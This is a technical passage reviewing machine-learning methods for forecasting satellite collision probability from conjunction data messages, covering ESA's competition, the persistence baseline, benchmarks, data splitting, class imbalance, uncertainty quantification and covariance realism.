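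To qualify for the test set, an event needed a last CDM within a day of TCA and at least one CDM from before the cut-off. Of the 10,460 events that qualified, 216 were high-risk. The organisers put 150 of these in the test set of 2,167 events and left the other 66 among the 8,293 qualifying events in the training set. High-risk events made up 6.9% of the test set but 0.8% of the qualifying training events. This imbalance was deliberate, and ESA warned participants about it because it affects any probability learned from these data.

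The score combined two measures, and lower was better:

$$L=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{HR}}{F_2},\qquad F_2=\frac{5pq}{4p+q}$$

$\mathrm{MSE}_{HR}$ is the mean squared error in $\log_{10} P_c$ over only the events that were high-risk. *Precision*, $p$, is the share of flagged events that were high-risk. *Recall*, $q$, is the share of high-risk events that the model flagged. $F_2$ gives more weight to recall than to precision, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

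Merz and Martinez Heras report that the organisers needed five attempts to reach this formula. Under plain squared error, confusing $10^{-26}$ with $10^{-23}$ counted as much as confusing $10^{-6}$ with $10^{-3}$. Weighting each error by the true risk let participants predict high risk everywhere with little penalty. Weighting by the larger of the true and predicted risks gave a very good score to anyone who predicted $10^{-7}$ every time.

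Even under the final version, a participant who decides that an event is low-risk does best to submit a number just under the threshold, whatever the evidence suggests, because this limits the squared error if the decision is wrong. The submitted values are therefore not best estimates of Pc. The organisers also never asked for a probability, so the competition's results don't show whether any model was calibrated.

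### Why persistence was so hard to beat

The *persistence baseline* predicts that the final risk will equal the latest reported risk. It needs no training and scored 0.694. The 96 teams made 862 submissions in two months, but only 12 teams did better.

| Entry | Score | $\mathrm{MSE}_{HR}$ | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sesc (1st) | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| dietmarw (2nd) | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
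| Magpies (3rd) | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |
| Persistence | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |

The winning team, sesc, was slightly worse than persistence at separating high-risk events from the rest. It won by estimating the size of the risk more accurately: its estimates were typically off by a factor of 4.3, compared with 5.2 for persistence.

Its method was a set of hand-written rules. The team had tried random forests and automated model building, but these did far better on the training data than on the test set. The rules raised forecasts for events just below the threshold, in an order that makes no physical sense. An event whose latest Pc was $10^{-6.2}$ received a forecast of $10^{-5.6}$, while an apparently safer one at $10^{-7}$ received $10^{-5}$. On the training data, the rules scored worse than persistence (1.077 against 0.804). The team also said it had used trial-and-error submissions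 to find high-risk events in the test set, as did 30% of the participants who answered a survey. When Uriot and colleagues tried the method on 505 random splits of the data, its average $F_2$ was 0.516, compared with 0.600 for persistence.

Persistence is a strong baseline partly because Pc changes mostly in response to tracking that hasn't happened yet. If the covariances and the other assumptions behind Pc were correct, today's Pc would equal the expected value of Pc after the next round of tracking, and no forecaster with only the CDM could predict that expected value better. A learned model can do better where those assumptions fail, for example if covariances are regularly too small for a certain type of object, or where it has information that the Pc calculation ignores.

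The logarithm of Pc is more predictable, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. Pc therefore drifts downwards in a typical event and jumps up in a few. The winning team used this drift by lowering its forecasts for the riskiest events.

Those jumps were the main difficulty. The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk events and raised the same 62 false alarms. In these events the risk jumped from one extreme to the other in the last two days, with no visible trend beforehand. Uncertainties were generally larger in the missed events than in the others, so Uriot and colleagues suggested that models should output a range of risks instead of one number.

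After the competition, they looked for evidence that a model could learn anything beyond persistence. They trained 5,000 sets of decision trees on the original split, and only one beat persistence on both the training and the test data. They then simulated 10,000 competitions with different random splits that kept the share of high-risk events equal in the training and test sets. The models' average $F_2$ was 0.607, against 0.600 for persistence, when a fifth of the events were held out for testing.

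Uriot and colleagues call this 1.3% gain statistically significant and consider it the strongest evidence that learning works on this problem. The gain is probably real, but the significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 505 splits as independent samples, although they all reshuffle the same 216 high-risk events. Either way, their choice to predict the *change* from the latest Pc to the final one is worth copying, because a model that learned nothing would then reproduce persistence.

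### The Neuraspace benchmark

A larger comparison followed in 2021 from Neuraspace, a Portuguese company. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for Collision Risk Prediction in Low Earth Orbit*, Abay, Caldas and colleagues used 2,202,566 CDMs from 119,852 events. ESA provided the data, which covered the same years. About 0.84% of the messages were high-risk. They used the competition's cut-off and threshold.

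| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.362 | 0.791 | 0.638 |
| Siamese network | 0.458 | 0.696 | 0.631 |
| CatBoost | 0.264 | 0.839 | 0.568 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.329 | 0.839 | 0.640 |

The Siamese network, which learns whether two events are similar, was meant to remove persistence's false alarms. It removed many but also lost some real high-risk events. Linear discriminant analysis finds the weighted sum of inputs that best separates two classes. Abay and colleagues used it to recover events that persistence had missed, and it recovered some but raised more false alarms. CatBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A fifth model, a Bayesian neural network, predicted the final value itself and had a slightly larger error than persistence (29.22 against 29.06).

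With eight times as many events as the public archive, the best learned model improved $F_2$ by 0.002. Most of the differences in the table are trades between precision and recall, which an analyst using persistence can also make, without any learning, by flagging events from a slightly lower latest Pc. When sesc moved the boundary from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6.04}$, $F_2$ rose on both the training and the test data. A fair comparison would therefore give persistence its own adjustable threshold.

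Persistence also has to produce probabilities before it can be compared with a model that outputs them. The analyst can get these by grouping past events by their latest Pc and calculating the share of each group that ended above the threshold. A model's probabilities are useful only if they improve on these shares.

### Splitting the archive

A test result describes future performance only if the test events are as new to the model as future events will be. Consecutive CDMs about the same conjunction are often nearly identical. If an analyst randomly splits individual messages between the training and test sets, some events will appear in both, and the model can score well by recognising them. All messages from an event must therefore go in the same set.

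Even a random split by event trains the model on events from before and after each test event, under the same solar activity and with the same sensors. In operation, the model is applied to events later than its training data, when the density of the upper atmosphere may have changed. Holding back the latest months for testing reproduces this situation. The competition's archive has no dates, so results based on it come from random or hand-picked splits and may overstate how well a model would perform in later years.

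Uriot and colleagues found that the recorded values cluster by mission, because missions fly at different altitudes, where the density of debris differs. The competition's data were split without accounting for this, which left some missions over-represented among the high-risk test events. For a model that an operator plans to use on a new satellite, the relevant test is to hold out entire missions.

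Analysts also need separate data for each decision they make. If they use the test events to choose a warning threshold or correct the probabilities, those events can no longer give an unbiased measure of performance. Using the test events to compute the averages that scale the inputs causes the same problem. Abay and colleagues computed these averages from the training data alone for their Siamese network.

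### Manoeuvres and missing values

When a satellite moves out of the way, the next CDM reports a low risk. A model trained on such events will learn the false pattern that high risks tend to disappear on their own, and its predictions may lead an operator to wait when waiting is dangerous. ESA dealt with this by deleting all messages from before the manoeuvre. Abay and colleagues kept only events in which they could confirm that no manoeuvre had taken place.

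Both solutions remove the false lesson but bias the sample. Operators move satellites when the risk is high close to TCA, so the deleted histories are the ones most likely to have ended above the threshold. Uriot and colleagues acknowledge that this reduced the number of high-risk events. A model trained on the remaining events will tend to give probabilities that are too low for the events that worry operators most. An operator with its own orbit data could avoid some of this bias by calculating what Pc would have been without the manoeuvre and using that value as the label.

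Missing values raise a similar problem, because they are rarely missing at random. For instance, a fragment without an estimated radar cross-section may be one that sensors seldom detect. Pinto and colleagues removed the columns with many gaps, including radar cross-section and solar activity, and then deleted every CDM that still had a missing value. Abay and colleagues found some features entirely absent and others missing in more than half of the CDMs. Uriot and colleagues left the gaps in place, since their decision-tree software can handle them. Leaving them in is usually better, because a gap can carry information and the same gaps will occur when the model is in use.

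### Filters that delete the unusual cases

Some extreme covariances are not measurements at all. In more than 6,000 of the Neuraspace CDMs, the covariance had a maximum entry of $4.068062\times10^{15}$ m². The square root of this number is about 63,781 km, or ten times the Earth's radius, so it is almost certainly a placeholder for an unknown covariance. The Pc formula nevertheless accepts it. With a hard-body radius of 10 m and this standard deviation in every direction,

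$$P_c\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{100}{2\times4.07\times10^{15}}\approx1.2\times10^{-14}$$

Abay and colleagues observed values of about $10^{-14}$ in these messages. This is the extreme case of probability dilution, where an object whose position is completely unknown is labeled "safe". An analyst should mark such covariances as missing and exclude the resulting Pc from the labels.

Other extreme covariances are real. Pinto and colleagues deleted CDMs in which any standard deviation exceeded a fixed limit:

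| Direction | Satellite | Other object |
|---|---|---|
| Radial (away from the Earth) | 20 m | 1,000 m |
| Along the track | 2,000 m | 100,000 m |
| Across the track | 10 m | 450 m |

Together with the deletion of missing values, these limits cut the archive from 199,082 CDMs to 156,668. Dropping events with only one message as well left 11,387 of the 15,321 events. Such cleaning makes training more stable, but limits like these are likely to remove many of the hardest cases from both the training and test data, because the events that none of the top ten teams predicted correctly had unusually large uncertainties. Any coverage or calibration measured afterwards applies only to the well-tracked events that passed the filter, while the operator will still receive warnings about the others.

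If an analyst needs to filter the training data, the test set should still include messages that the filter would remove, and the analyst should report results for them separately. In operation, the software should apply the same limits to incoming messages and send any that fall outside them to a person. Any forecast for those messages should not look as reliable as the rest.

### Class imbalance

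High-risk events are so rare that a model can miss all of them and still have high accuracy. *Machine learning-based risk classification of space debris conjunction events* (Kalyanaraman, Ansuman and colleagues, 2026) used 14,657 CDMs from 2,531 events, of which 12 had a Pc above $10^{-4}$. Its first model was a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The model had an accuracy of 99.44% but a recall of zero, because it missed every high-risk event. Labelling all 2,531 events safe would have been 99.5% accurate.

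The forest may have learned something despite the zero. By default, such a model flags an event only if its score exceeds 0.5. When 1 event in 210 is risky, even a good model may never score an event that high, although it might still rank the risky events at the top.

Kalyanaraman and colleagues then lowered the threshold to the value that maximized $F_2$ and balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial risky events. It picks a real risky event, finds a similar one, and places a new event at a random point on the line between them. Recall rose to 1.00 and precision to 0.15. Because they made both changes together, their results don't show whether the artificial events were necessary.

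They correctly set aside 30% of the events before creating any artificial ones, so no copy of a test event could enter the training data. However, they do not state which data they used to choose the threshold. If they chose it on the test set, the perfect recall is partly a result of fitting the threshold to those events. In any case, the test set can only have contained three or four risky events, far too few to establish a detection rate.

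The reported figures also conflict. A precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1.00 give an $F_2$ of 0.47, but the published value is 0.61. An accuracy of 95.12% on about 760 events with no misses implies about 37 false alarms, but the text mentions 11.

The inputs also come from the CDM closest to TCA, so the model mostly had to reproduce the Pc formula and did little forecasting. The training set had only about eight real risky events. SMOTE can interpolate between them, but it can't generate a type of dangerous encounter that none of them represents.

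### Correcting the odds

Balancing the classes also changes what the model's score means. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an event is risky given its data equal the starting odds, before seeing the data, multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly the data point to risk. A model trained on equal numbers of risky and safe events learns starting odds of 1 to 1, which are wrong for real use even though the factor can be correct.

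Let $s$ be the model's score, $\pi_s$ the share of risky events in the training data after balancing, and $\pi$ their real share. The corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Suppose the score is 0.9, the training classes were balanced, and 0.3% of real events are risky. The score corresponds to odds of 9, and the balanced classes to odds of 1. The real starting odds are 0.003/0.997, or about 0.00301. Multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of real to training odds gives 0.0271, a probability of about 2.6%. An operator who read the score as a probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of 34. The score would have to reach 0.997 to indicate a real probability of 50%.

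The correction doesn't change the order of the events, so it makes no difference to an analyst who only needs to know which warnings to read first. It matters when someone interprets the number as a probability. Giving risky events extra weight in training, as Abay and colleagues did with CatBoost, causes the same distortion.

The formula is exact only if balancing changes the proportions of the classes and nothing else. Randomly copying risky events or randomly discarding safe ones approximately meets this condition. SMOTE does not, because its artificial events also alter the range of features that risky events appear to have. The corrected probabilities therefore need checking against untouched events in their natural proportions. Training on the natural proportions and lowering the warning threshold avoids the problem.

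ESA's competition data need a correction even without balancing. The starting odds in the test set were about 9.3 times those among the comparable training events. An event with a true probability of 10% in the training mix would have a probability of about 51% in the test mix. A model that was perfectly calibrated on the training events would have appeared to badly underestimate probabilities in the test.

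### Applying test results to a realistic mix

The share of risky events also affects how many of a model's warnings are false. Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model for a CDM-Based Conjunction Analysis Framework*, used 1,075 low-Earth-orbit events from the archive of TÜBİTAK UZAY, a Turkish space research institute. Their model predicts the Pc in an event's next CDM. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) first detects changes between neighbouring messages, and a Transformer then learns how much weight to give each message. Each message supplies 44 inputs, including trends in Pc and miss distance.

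Tok and colleagues kept all messages from an event on the same side of the split and held out 133 events for testing. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, the model flagged 130 of 153 risky samples and 52 of 886 safe ones. Each sample is one prediction of a next message, and an event can contribute several, so the samples provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would. At the event level, the model flagged 13 of 16 risky events and 5 of 117 safe ones.

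By sample, 71% of the warnings were correct. But about 15% of the test samples were risky, compared with 2% of the events that qualified for ESA's test set and far fewer at a stricter threshold. Suppose that an operator receives warnings about 10,000 events, of which 30 are risky, and that the model's error rates stay the same:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 risky events | about 25 | about 5 |
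| 9,970 safe events | about 585 | about 9,385 |

Only about 4% of the flagged events would now be risky. The model would still save an analyst from reading about 9,400 messages, but it would miss one risky event in six. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because a broader collection of events would include many with a negligible Pc that are easy to dismiss.

Tok and colleagues report no persistence baseline, which would be hard to beat here because the next CDM may arrive only hours after the latest. A correct label at $10^{-6}$ also doesn't ensure a correct decision at the usual manoeuvre threshold of $10^{-4}$. In one of their examples, the model predicted a Pc of $1.95\times10^{-5}$, too low to call for a manoeuvre, but the next CDM gave $1.23\times10^{-4}$, which is above the threshold.

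## Forecasting a range of outcomes instead of one

Tok and colleagues' model takes covariances as inputs but returns a single number, so it could not indicate that the risk might jump above the manoeuvre threshold, as it did in their example. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast was −4.71 and the threshold is −4. If errors in such forecasts were Gaussian with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 8%. With a standard deviation of a full power of ten, it would be about 24%, and an operator might start planning a manoeuvre.

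A model can also give the probability of one particular outcome. In *Contextual Predictive Model for Early Identification of High-Covariance Conjunctions*, Olson, Reid and colleagues describe a classifier that estimates how likely the position uncertainty is to exceed 1 km one day before TCA. A full distribution is more flexible because an analyst can use it to find the probability of crossing any threshold.

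### A distribution without any learning

The covariance in a CDM already implies a distribution over later messages. Let $D_0$ be today's covariance in the conjunction plane and $D_1$ the smaller covariance expected after more tracking. If both are correct, the later estimate of the miss vector has a Gaussian distribution centred on today's estimate, with covariance $D_0-D_1$, which is the part of the uncertainty that the new tracking removes.

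To forecast the later Pc, an analyst draws many later estimates from this distribution, computes Pc for each one using $D_1$, and counts how many exceed the threshold. For the invented fragment, the standard deviations fall from 1,000 m and 100 m to 200 m and 50 m, so the later estimate has standard deviations of about 980 m and 87 m around today's estimate of 500 m and 100 m. With a hard-body radius of 10 m, today's Pc is 2.7 in 10,000, which is above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Only about 21% of the draws exceed that threshold, so the Pc will probably be below it in three days.

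This calculation needs a value for $D_1$, which depends on future tracking, and it carries over any error in $D_0$. A learned model can estimate both from past events. A model that outputs distributions should at least beat this calculation, just as one that outputs single values should beat persistence.

### Two sources of spread

Let $x$ be the messages received so far, $y$ the quantity to forecast, $\omega$ the model's parameters and $\mathcal D$ the training data. A Bayesian forecast averages over all the parameters that the data leave plausible:

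$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)\,d\omega$$

The distribution $p(y\mid x,\omega)$ describes how much outcomes vary even when the parameters are known, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The distribution $p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)$ describes how uncertain the parameters are, which is epistemic. If a model with parameters $\omega$ predicts a mean $\mu_\omega$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\omega$, the total variance is

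$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{E}_\omega\left[\sigma^2_\omega(x)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_\omega\left[\mu_\omega(x)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, so practical methods approximate it with a few samples or leave out one of the two terms. None of them accounts for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

### Networks that output a mean and a variance

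The cheapest method gives the network a second output, so that it predicts both $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$. Training then minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which for a Gaussian is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The training loss penalizes large errors heavily when $\sigma$ is small, but it also penalizes a large $\sigma$ directly. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error on similar events. The network therefore learns which events are hard to predict, with almost no extra computation in training or use.

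The variance captures only aleatoric uncertainty. The network will still output some variance for a type of encounter it has never seen, but it has no data to base it on. A network that has partly memorised its training events makes small errors on them, learns a small $\sigma$, and is then overconfident about new events. A single Gaussian also poorly describes an event whose risk may either fade or jump. A network can instead output several weighted Gaussians, though it needs enough examples of jumps to learn the weights.

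*Continuous-Time Probabilistic Correctors for Uncertainty-Aware Physics-Based Spacecraft Trajectory Forecasting* (Shahid, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts orbits instead of CDMs. It starts from the path predicted by GMAT, NASA's trajectory software. A network takes GMAT's errors from a recent period with observations and forecasts its errors over the following two to four days, without observations. For each moment, the network outputs a mean correction $\mu$ and a triangular matrix $L$ with a positive diagonal, which ensures that the covariance matrix $\Sigma=LL^T$ cannot imply a negative variance.

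The errors follow a Student-t distribution, which allows more large errors than a Gaussian. Training also uses the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathrm{E}|Y-y|-\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{E}|Y-Y'|$$

where $y$ is the actual error and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent samples from the forecast. The score improves when samples are close to the actual error, but the second term stops the model from shrinking all its samples to a single guess. Shahid and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than GMAT alone across six test periods with real spacecraft data. The method needs a recent history of observed errors, which may not exist for a rarely tracked fragment.

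These forecasts can still be overconfident. The paper's formula for the uncertainty ellipsoid uses the chi-squared limit, which is correct for Gaussian errors. With the heaviest tails the model allows, an ellipsoid meant to contain 95% of errors would contain only about 82%, unless the analyst first rescales $\Sigma$ to the true covariance.

### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Normally, all units are active after training. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps switching units off during use and runs the network many times on the same input. Each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the results approximates the epistemic uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than usual, but forecasting takes more because each sample requires its own run.

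Pinto and colleagues used this method in 2020 for one of the first probabilistic forecasts of CDMs. They predicted whole messages because an operator can check a forecast of physical quantities and compute Pc from it with established methods, neither of which is possible with only a "high risk" label. Their model is a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which processes messages in order and keeps a running summary of them. It has two layers of 256 units, switches off 20% of the units at a time, and predicts 52 values in the next CDM, including its arrival time.

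To forecast a whole event, the software samples a next message, feeds it back in as if it were real, samples the one after that, and continues to TCA. Repeating this gives many possible histories. An analyst can compute Pc from the last message of each history and count how many of these values exceed a threshold.

Pinto and colleagues tested the model on events that it had not seen in training:

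| Forecast of the next CDM | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last message | 0.2433 |
| One dropout sample | 0.1753 |
| Mean of 50 dropout samples | 0.1419 |

The error averages over values all scaled to the same spread, so a model could achieve these results by predicting covariance entries well, without forecasting Pc any better than persistence. A lower error also does not show that the spread of the samples is right. The paper does not test calibration or coverage. It only plots one event in which later messages agreed with the forecast.

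The published errors do allow a rough check. Let $b$ be the squared error of the average over infinitely many samples, and $v$ the variance of the samples. The expected error is $b+v$ for one sample and $b+v/50$ for the mean of 50, so

$$b+v=0.1753,\qquad b+\frac{v}{50}=0.1419$$

which gives $v\approx0.034$ and $b\approx0.141$. If the samples described the full uncertainty, $b$ and $v$ would be equal. Instead, the typical error is about twice the typical spread. If the errors were Gaussian and this ratio were the same for every value, an interval meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain about 66%. The ratio surely differs between values, so the 66% is only an indication, but the overconfidence is large.

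This is also expected from the method, because a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome, and dropout shows only how uncertain that average is. Suppose that 90% of events with a certain history end at a Pc of $10^{-10}$ and 10% jump to $10^{-4}$. The average on the logarithmic scale is −9.4, so all the dropout samples will lie near that value. The operator sees a narrow range around a value that never occurs and doesn't see the 10% chance of a dangerous outcome. Feeding samples back into the network does not restore the missing randomness, because each step again produces something close to an average. Adding a variance output would help.

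The analyst also chooses what share of units to switch off. A higher share usually gives a wider spread, however much training data there is, so the analyst needs to check the spread against held-out events.

### Ensembles

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. Their predictions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and are more likely to differ elsewhere, so the spread among them estimates the epistemic term. If each network also outputs a variance, the ensemble can estimate the aleatoric term too.

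Suppose five networks forecast a final $\log_{10}P_c$ of −5.4, −5.2, −5.0, −4.9 and −4.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The forecasts average −5.0 and have a variance of 0.092. Adding the networks' own variance of 0.36 gives 0.452, or a standard deviation of 0.67. If the combined distribution is roughly Gaussian, the chance that the final $P_c$ exceeds $10^{-4}$ is about 7%. Using only the variance between the forecasts would give about 1 in 2,000.

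Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. This is manageable for CDM models, which are small by current standards (Pinto and colleagues' network has 857,140 parameters). The more serious limitation is that all five are trained on the same archive. If a filter has removed the poorly tracked events, or if the recorded covariances are regularly too small, the networks can all give the same wrong answer. Published ensembles trained on CDMs are hard to find. Pinto and colleagues report results for a single trained network, as do Tok and colleagues, so it is unclear how much a second network's predictions would have differed.

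### The Kessler library and its synthetic events

Pinto and colleagues' approach later became part of an open-source Python package, which Acciarini, Pinto and colleagues describe in *Kessler*. With it, an operator can load CDMs, train the dropout network on its own archive, and forecast either the next message or the rest of an event.

The package also contains a simulator that generates artificial events. It draws the orbits, masses and areas of two objects from distributions based on the US catalogue and an ESA database, and propagates both orbits. If the objects come close enough to trigger a warning, it simulates radar measurements with random errors, propagates each resulting estimate to TCA, and writes a CDM. The simulator can also search for the orbits and measurement errors that would explain a set of real messages.

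The true paths are known for synthetic events, unlike for archived ones. An analyst could generate thousands of collisions, or of encounters with poorly tracked debris, and check what a model forecasts for them. The simulator is therefore useful for training a model on rare cases and for finding its faults.

The simulator is less suitable for establishing how reliable a model is on real events. Acciarini and colleagues adjusted the simulated measurement errors until the covariances at TCA matched those in ESA's data, so if ESA's covariances are too small, the simulated errors will be too. Their early version also used a fast, low-precision method to propagate orbits. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on simulated events and still be wrong about real ones. The paper gives no accuracy or calibration figures for either the network or the simulator.

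### A hidden Markov model of the risk

An explicit Bayesian model has far fewer parameters than a neural network, so an analyst can estimate the full distribution of those parameters. *Predicting the Probability of Collision of a Satellite with Space Debris* (Catulo, Soares and Guimarães, 2023) tests a *hidden Markov model*, because the success of persistence in ESA's competition suggested that each message depends mainly on the one before it. In this model, every event is in one of a few unseen states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces risk values scattered around its own typical level.

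The only input is the sequence of $\log_{10}P_c$ values, limited to between −30 and 0. The parameters are the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving between states, and the mean and spread of the values each state produces. Catulo and colleagues tried four to ten states and chose eight by cross-validation. They used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that draws many sets of parameters in proportion to their plausibility given the data, and made forecasts with 400 of these sets. Variation between the sets represents epistemic uncertainty, and random movement between and within states represents aleatoric uncertainty. The sampling is slow, and with more than ten states, separate runs began to converge to different answers.

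They trained and tested the model on ESA's original training data. They cleaned the data using covariance limits like those of Pinto and colleagues, which left 7,187 low-risk events and 50 high-risk events (those with a final Pc above $10^{-6}$). Cleaning seems to have removed about a quarter of the high-risk events but only an eighth of the low-risk ones, based on Uriot and colleagues' count of qualifying events in the same data.

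The test set had 1,449 events, of which 10 were high-risk. The model and persistence both flagged the same seven of these and missed the other three. Persistence raised 41 false alarms, and the model raised 33 of those and no others. The reduction is modest, and persistence might have matched it with a slightly higher threshold on the latest Pc.

The forecast ranges are less convincing. Catulo and colleagues claim in their abstract that the prediction uncertainties "nicely reflect the accuracy of the predicted risk", but acknowledge in their results that the 95% intervals covered the high-risk values poorly. The forecasts also seemed to have an upper limit. The researchers suggest adding more high-risk examples and more inputs, which would probably help, but several of their simplifications also make the intervals too narrow.

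The model forecasts only the next message but is judged against the last one, which may come two days later. To give every training event the same length, Catulo and colleagues filled gaps by repeating the latest message until there were three a day. These copies make risk look steadier than it is, and they count as extra evidence, which makes the parameters appear more certain. The forecast can have several peaks, one for each state the event might move to, but the software replaces it with a single truncated Gaussian. Any event whose latest value is −30 receives a forecast of exactly −30. Catulo and colleagues found no high-risk events in that group, but there were too few high-risk events overall for this to justify complete certainty.

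### When the next message will arrive

An operator who decides to wait for better data also needs to know whether another message will come in time. Caldas, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Avoidance behave as a Poisson Process*, model the arrival times alone. They assume that messages about event $k$ arrive at random with a constant rate $\lambda_k$ per day. The probability of at least one message in the next $s$ days is then

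$$1-e^{-\lambda_k s}$$

Most events have too few messages to estimate the rate reliably. The model therefore starts from a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describes how rates vary across past events. After $n$ gaps between messages with a total length of $T$ days, the distribution for this event becomes

$$\lambda_k\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha+n,\;\beta+T)$$

The estimate stays close to the typical rate when an event has few messages and follows the event's own history more closely as messages accumulate. The update takes one addition per parameter, so its computation time is negligible.

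On 50,523 test events, the predicted arrival time of the next message had a root-mean-square error of 0.251 days, or about six hours. Estimating each event's rate from its own messages alone gave an error of 0.296 days, and assuming the next gap would equal the last gave 0.437 days.

Caldas and colleagues also checked their probabilities against what happened. They grouped events by the estimated probability of receiving another message by 1.3 days before TCA:

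| Estimated probability | Share that received a message |
|---|---|
| 0.704 to 0.753 | 0.765 |
| 0.753 to 0.803 | 0.840 |
| 0.803 to 0.852 | 0.904 |
| 0.852 to 0.901 | 0.940 |
| 0.901 to 0.951 | 0.967 |
| 0.951 to 1.0 | 1.000 |

Messages arrived more often than forecast in every group. The difference is at most 5 percentage points when measured from the upper end of each group, as the paper does, and between 2 and 8 points when measured from the middle. Caldas and colleagues argue that underconfidence is the safer error here. An operator who underestimates the chance of new data may manoeuvre unnecessarily, but the opposite error may mean waiting for a message that never comes.

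Part of the bias may come from using only the most probable rate, which lies below the average of a gamma distribution. Take $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$, with three gaps totalling two days. The most probable rate is 1.5 a day, which gives a 65% chance of a message within 0.7 days. Averaging over all plausible rates gives

$$1-\left(\frac{\beta+T}{\beta+T+s}\right)^{\alpha+n}=1-\left(\frac{4}{4.7}\right)^{7}\approx0.68$$

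The average is just as easy to compute and includes the epistemic uncertainty that a single rate leaves out.

The arrival times also fit a Poisson process less well than the paper's title implies. If gaps were independent and the rate constant, predicting that each gap will equal the last would have at most twice the mean squared error of the Bayesian forecast. Its error was three times as large (0.191 against 0.063). Messages may become more frequent close to TCA, as Caldas and colleagues suspect, or a long gap may tend to precede a short one, as happens when one message on a regular schedule is late.

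Guimaraes, Soares and Manfletti (2023), in *Statistical Learning of Conjunction Data Messages Through a Bayesian Non-Homogeneous Poisson Process*, replace the constant rate with one that changes over time, $\lambda(t)$. The expected number of messages between times $a$ and $b$ is then $\int_a^b\lambda(t)\,dt$, and the probability of at least one is

$$1-\exp\left(-\int_a^b\lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

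A non-homogeneous Poisson process, whose rate can change over time, can represent messages that become more frequent as the time of closest approach (TCA) nears. But it treats the numbers of messages in separate periods as independent, so it cannot represent a regular schedule.

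## Estimating position uncertainty with learned models

An operator who waits for another message hopes it will have a smaller covariance. Some models predict that covariance, or supply one where a catalogue has none, without changing the Pc formula. These covariances help only if they match the position errors that actually occur, a property called *covariance realism*.

### What a wrong covariance does to Pc

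Suppose the real standard deviations are $k$ times the reported ones. By the small-circle approximation, the correct Pc is the reported Pc multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\exp\left[\frac{t}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)\right]$$

where $t$ is the squared length of the estimated miss, measured in reported standard deviations.

In the branch of the invented example where the risk faded, the fragment had an estimated miss of 700 m and 50 m two days before TCA, with standard deviations of 200 m and 50 m. This gives a $t$ of 13.25 and a Pc of about 7 in a million. If the real errors are twice as large, the correct Pc is 36 times as high, or about 2.4 in 10,000, and the operator should manoeuvre. Five days before TCA, $t$ was only 1.25, and the same mistake would make Pc too high, at 2.7 in 10,000 instead of 1.1. A covariance that is too small therefore makes Pc too low when the objects look well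 separated and too high when the estimated miss is short.

A covariance that is too large causes the reverse errors. If the messages two days before TCA had reported 400 m and 100 m when 200 m and 50 m were correct, the operator would have moved the satellite to avoid a risk of 7 in a million. A much larger covariance would lower Pc towards zero through probability dilution.

A model trained on computed collision probabilities (Pc) inherits the errors in those values. If the Pc for a fragment is too low, the archive records the event as low-risk, and a model that predicts "low risk" appears correct.

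### The chi-square test

The standard test compares predicted positions with more accurate positions that become available later. For each prediction, the analyst computes the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures the error in units of the reported uncertainty:

$$d^2=(x_{\text{pred}}-x_{\text{later}})^{T}\,(\Sigma_{\text{pred}}+\Sigma_{\text{later}})^{-1}\,(x_{\text{pred}}-x_{\text{later}})$$

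The two covariances add only if the errors are independent. If the errors are Gaussian and the covariances are right, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each direction in space. Its average is then 3, and 95% of its values lie below 7.8.

If the errors are twice as large as reported in every direction, every $d^2$ is four times as large as it should be, and the average rises to 12. An ellipsoid meant to contain 95% of positions contains only about 42%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the widest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, which here would be about 0.57. About a dozen independent errors would usually be enough to reject the covariance at the 99.9% level. Errors in positions taken minutes apart on the same predicted path are not independent.

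A high average does not reveal what went wrong. *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (2025) divides it into two parts:

$$\mathrm{E}[d^2]=\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{true}}\right)+b^{T}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

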